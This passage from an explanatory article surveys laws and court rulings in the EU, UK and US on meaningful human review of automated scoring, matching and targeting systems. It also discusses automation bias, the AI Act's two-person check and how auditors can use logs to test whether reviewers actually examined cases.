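Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

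About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions at the talks need consensus among the treaty's 128 members, so a single country can block one. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations. The General Assembly can decide by vote, so a treaty negotiated there could go ahead without the objectors, but it would not bind them.

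Even a binding treaty might not apply to Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

The talks could still affect such software indirectly if governments agree on what human control requires and then apply that standard more widely. Governments have struggled to agree even on wording. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints in early 2026 that a draft had dropped previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Of the three, traceability matters most for later investigations because it would let investigators connect a strike to the data and people behind it.

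### When a score counts as the decision

European data-protection law gives people enforceable rights that the military rules do not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law still require safeguards. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

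In guidance they endorsed in 2018, European data-protection regulators tried to stop organisations from avoiding the rule by adding a token reviewer. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

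The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies might have avoided responsibility for the automated part. SCHUFA could have said it decided nothing, and the lender could have said that a person made the decision but that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

This test concerns how much the score influences people, regardless of its accuracy. A bank that followed a highly accurate score 99 times in 100 could still fall under Article 22. The test therefore avoids the problem with override rates, which don't show whether reviewers deferred to the score or had good reason to agree with it.

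National courts have also examined whether formal human involvement was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to remove several drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

The GDPR does not apply to police investigations of crimes or to activities outside EU law, such as national security. A separate EU directive restricts solely automated decisions by police in similar terms. A court might apply the SCHUFA reasoning to a police score that officers nearly always follow, but the judgment does not settle that.

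### Limits on passenger screening and police searches

European courts have set more detailed requirements for security work. Under a 2016 EU law, police units compare airline passengers' records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must individually review every match by non-automated means before passing it on.

The Court of Justice upheld that law in June 2022 but interpreted it strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks to be false matches. Before review, the checks therefore had a precision of at most about 17 per cent. Reviewers rejected most of the software's matches, whereas ICE officers overrode only 3 per cent of detention recommendations. This does not establish that the matches the reviewers accepted were right.

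The Court required governments to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in the listed crimes. Staff must document the review, and authorities must prefer its result to the automated one. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention, because a reviewer might be unable to find out why the program had flagged someone. Belgium's Constitutional Court, which had referred the case, annulled parts of the Belgian law in 2023.

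Germany's Constitutional Court has set limits on police data analysis that apply before a human reviews the results. In February 2023 it ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg combine and analyse their databases. Hesse was already using a platform built on Palantir's software. The court held that combining existing records can intrude on privacy in a new way, because it can reveal things about people that no single file contains.

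The more kinds of data the police combine and the more open-ended their search methods, the stronger the justification they need. The most intrusive analysis requires a sufficiently specific danger to a particularly important interest, such as a person's life. Legislators can permit searches on weaker grounds if they restrict the data and methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 while the state rewrote it.

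Under this approach, the officials in Adam Novak's case would have needed legal grounds for feeding the health programme's file into the platform. A conscientious supervisor at the end of the process could not have made up for a lack of legal grounds.

### The AI Act's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse that output. Many uses in policing, migration and public benefits count as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

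Making a reviewer aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. In the face-matching experiments described earlier, labels swayed people even after researchers told them to ignore the labels. The Act sets a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

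How much a second person checking separately helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers wrongly accepted 25 per cent of non-matching pairs labelled "same person". Two such reviewers would both accept only about 6 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but the figure could stay close to 25 per cent if the same lookalikes fooled them both. Requiring two confirmations would also leave more suspects unidentified, because independent reviewers would both confirm only 52 per cent of true matches, compared with 72 per cent for one reviewer. Trained staff might do better, but would face the same trade-off between false matches and missed ones.

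EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or detention in these fields. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover software like Maven when armed forces use it only for those purposes.

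Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaching them. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration.

### British and American tests for civilian agencies

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. People affected by a significant automated decision have a right to be told about it, challenge it and obtain human intervention.

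The Act does not define a meaningful contribution, but ministers can make regulations on what counts. The Act also lets police postpone the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. By then, officers may already have made an arrest. The data-protection regulator and the courts can enforce the new test, but no published ruling is known to have depended on it.

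An earlier British case shows that courts might not accept human review as making up for other failings. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, and an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also held that the officer's check did not excuse the force from finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex, observing that people make mistakes in identification too.

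American civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. If AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, the system counts as high-impact. The agency must test and monitor the system, train its users, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

The agency decides whether a system meets that description, so the Department of Homeland Security could place ELITE outside the safeguards. "Principal basis" resembles the European "draws strongly", but in Europe an affected person can ask a court to apply the test. The American memorandum gives nobody a right to sue over a wrong classification. The budget office, inspectors general and the GAO can question a classification, and outsiders can compare agencies' published inventories of AI systems with other evidence.

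### Which requirements an auditor can check from logs

Most of these rules call for a competent reviewer who can reject the software's output, but few ensure that the reviewer has enough time or sees evidence the software did not use.

| Rule | Independent evidence | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Whatever is feasible | Only as part of "feasible" | Legal training and advice | Duty to cancel | Not specified |
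| Directive 3000.09, for weapons | Not specified | Not specified | Required | Required | Testing |
| GDPR Article 22, with guidance | All relevant data | Not specified | Required | Required | Only if people complain |
| EU passenger-records law | Individual review | Not specified | Objective criteria for staff | Human result prevails | Internal monitoring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Not specified | Not specified | Required | Required | Monitoring of the system |
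| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Not specified | Not specified | Required | Required | Monitoring of the system |

None of them sets a minimum time per case. A fixed minimum would be a crude rule, since a clear match may take seconds and a disputed one several hours. Staff could also meet it by leaving a file open while doing something else. But an agency could publish how long reviews take, and a log already holds most of the information needed.

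The AI Act will require logs for biometric systems to record who verified each match. If two officers confirmed a face four seconds apart, an auditor would have reason to doubt that the second had examined it separately. Logs can also show how often reviewers in each office refused, but not whether they feared a bad appraisal for refusing.

A log is much more useful when an auditor also checks the facts. Suppose an agency approved 1,200 addresses in a month, and the log shows that reviewers opened the source records for 300 of them and saw only a summary for the other 900. The auditor takes a random sample from each group and checks who lives at those addresses. If 20 per cent of the first sample and 40 per cent of the second are wrong, the agency approved about 420 wrong addresses, or 35 per cent of the total. The auditor still could not tell whether opening the records caused the lower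 error rate, because reviewers might have opened them mainly in easier cases.

Auditors also need the logs to be kept long enough to examine. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, while the passenger-records law requires logs to be kept for five years. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government conceded that its debts were unlawful. An agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted most of them by then.
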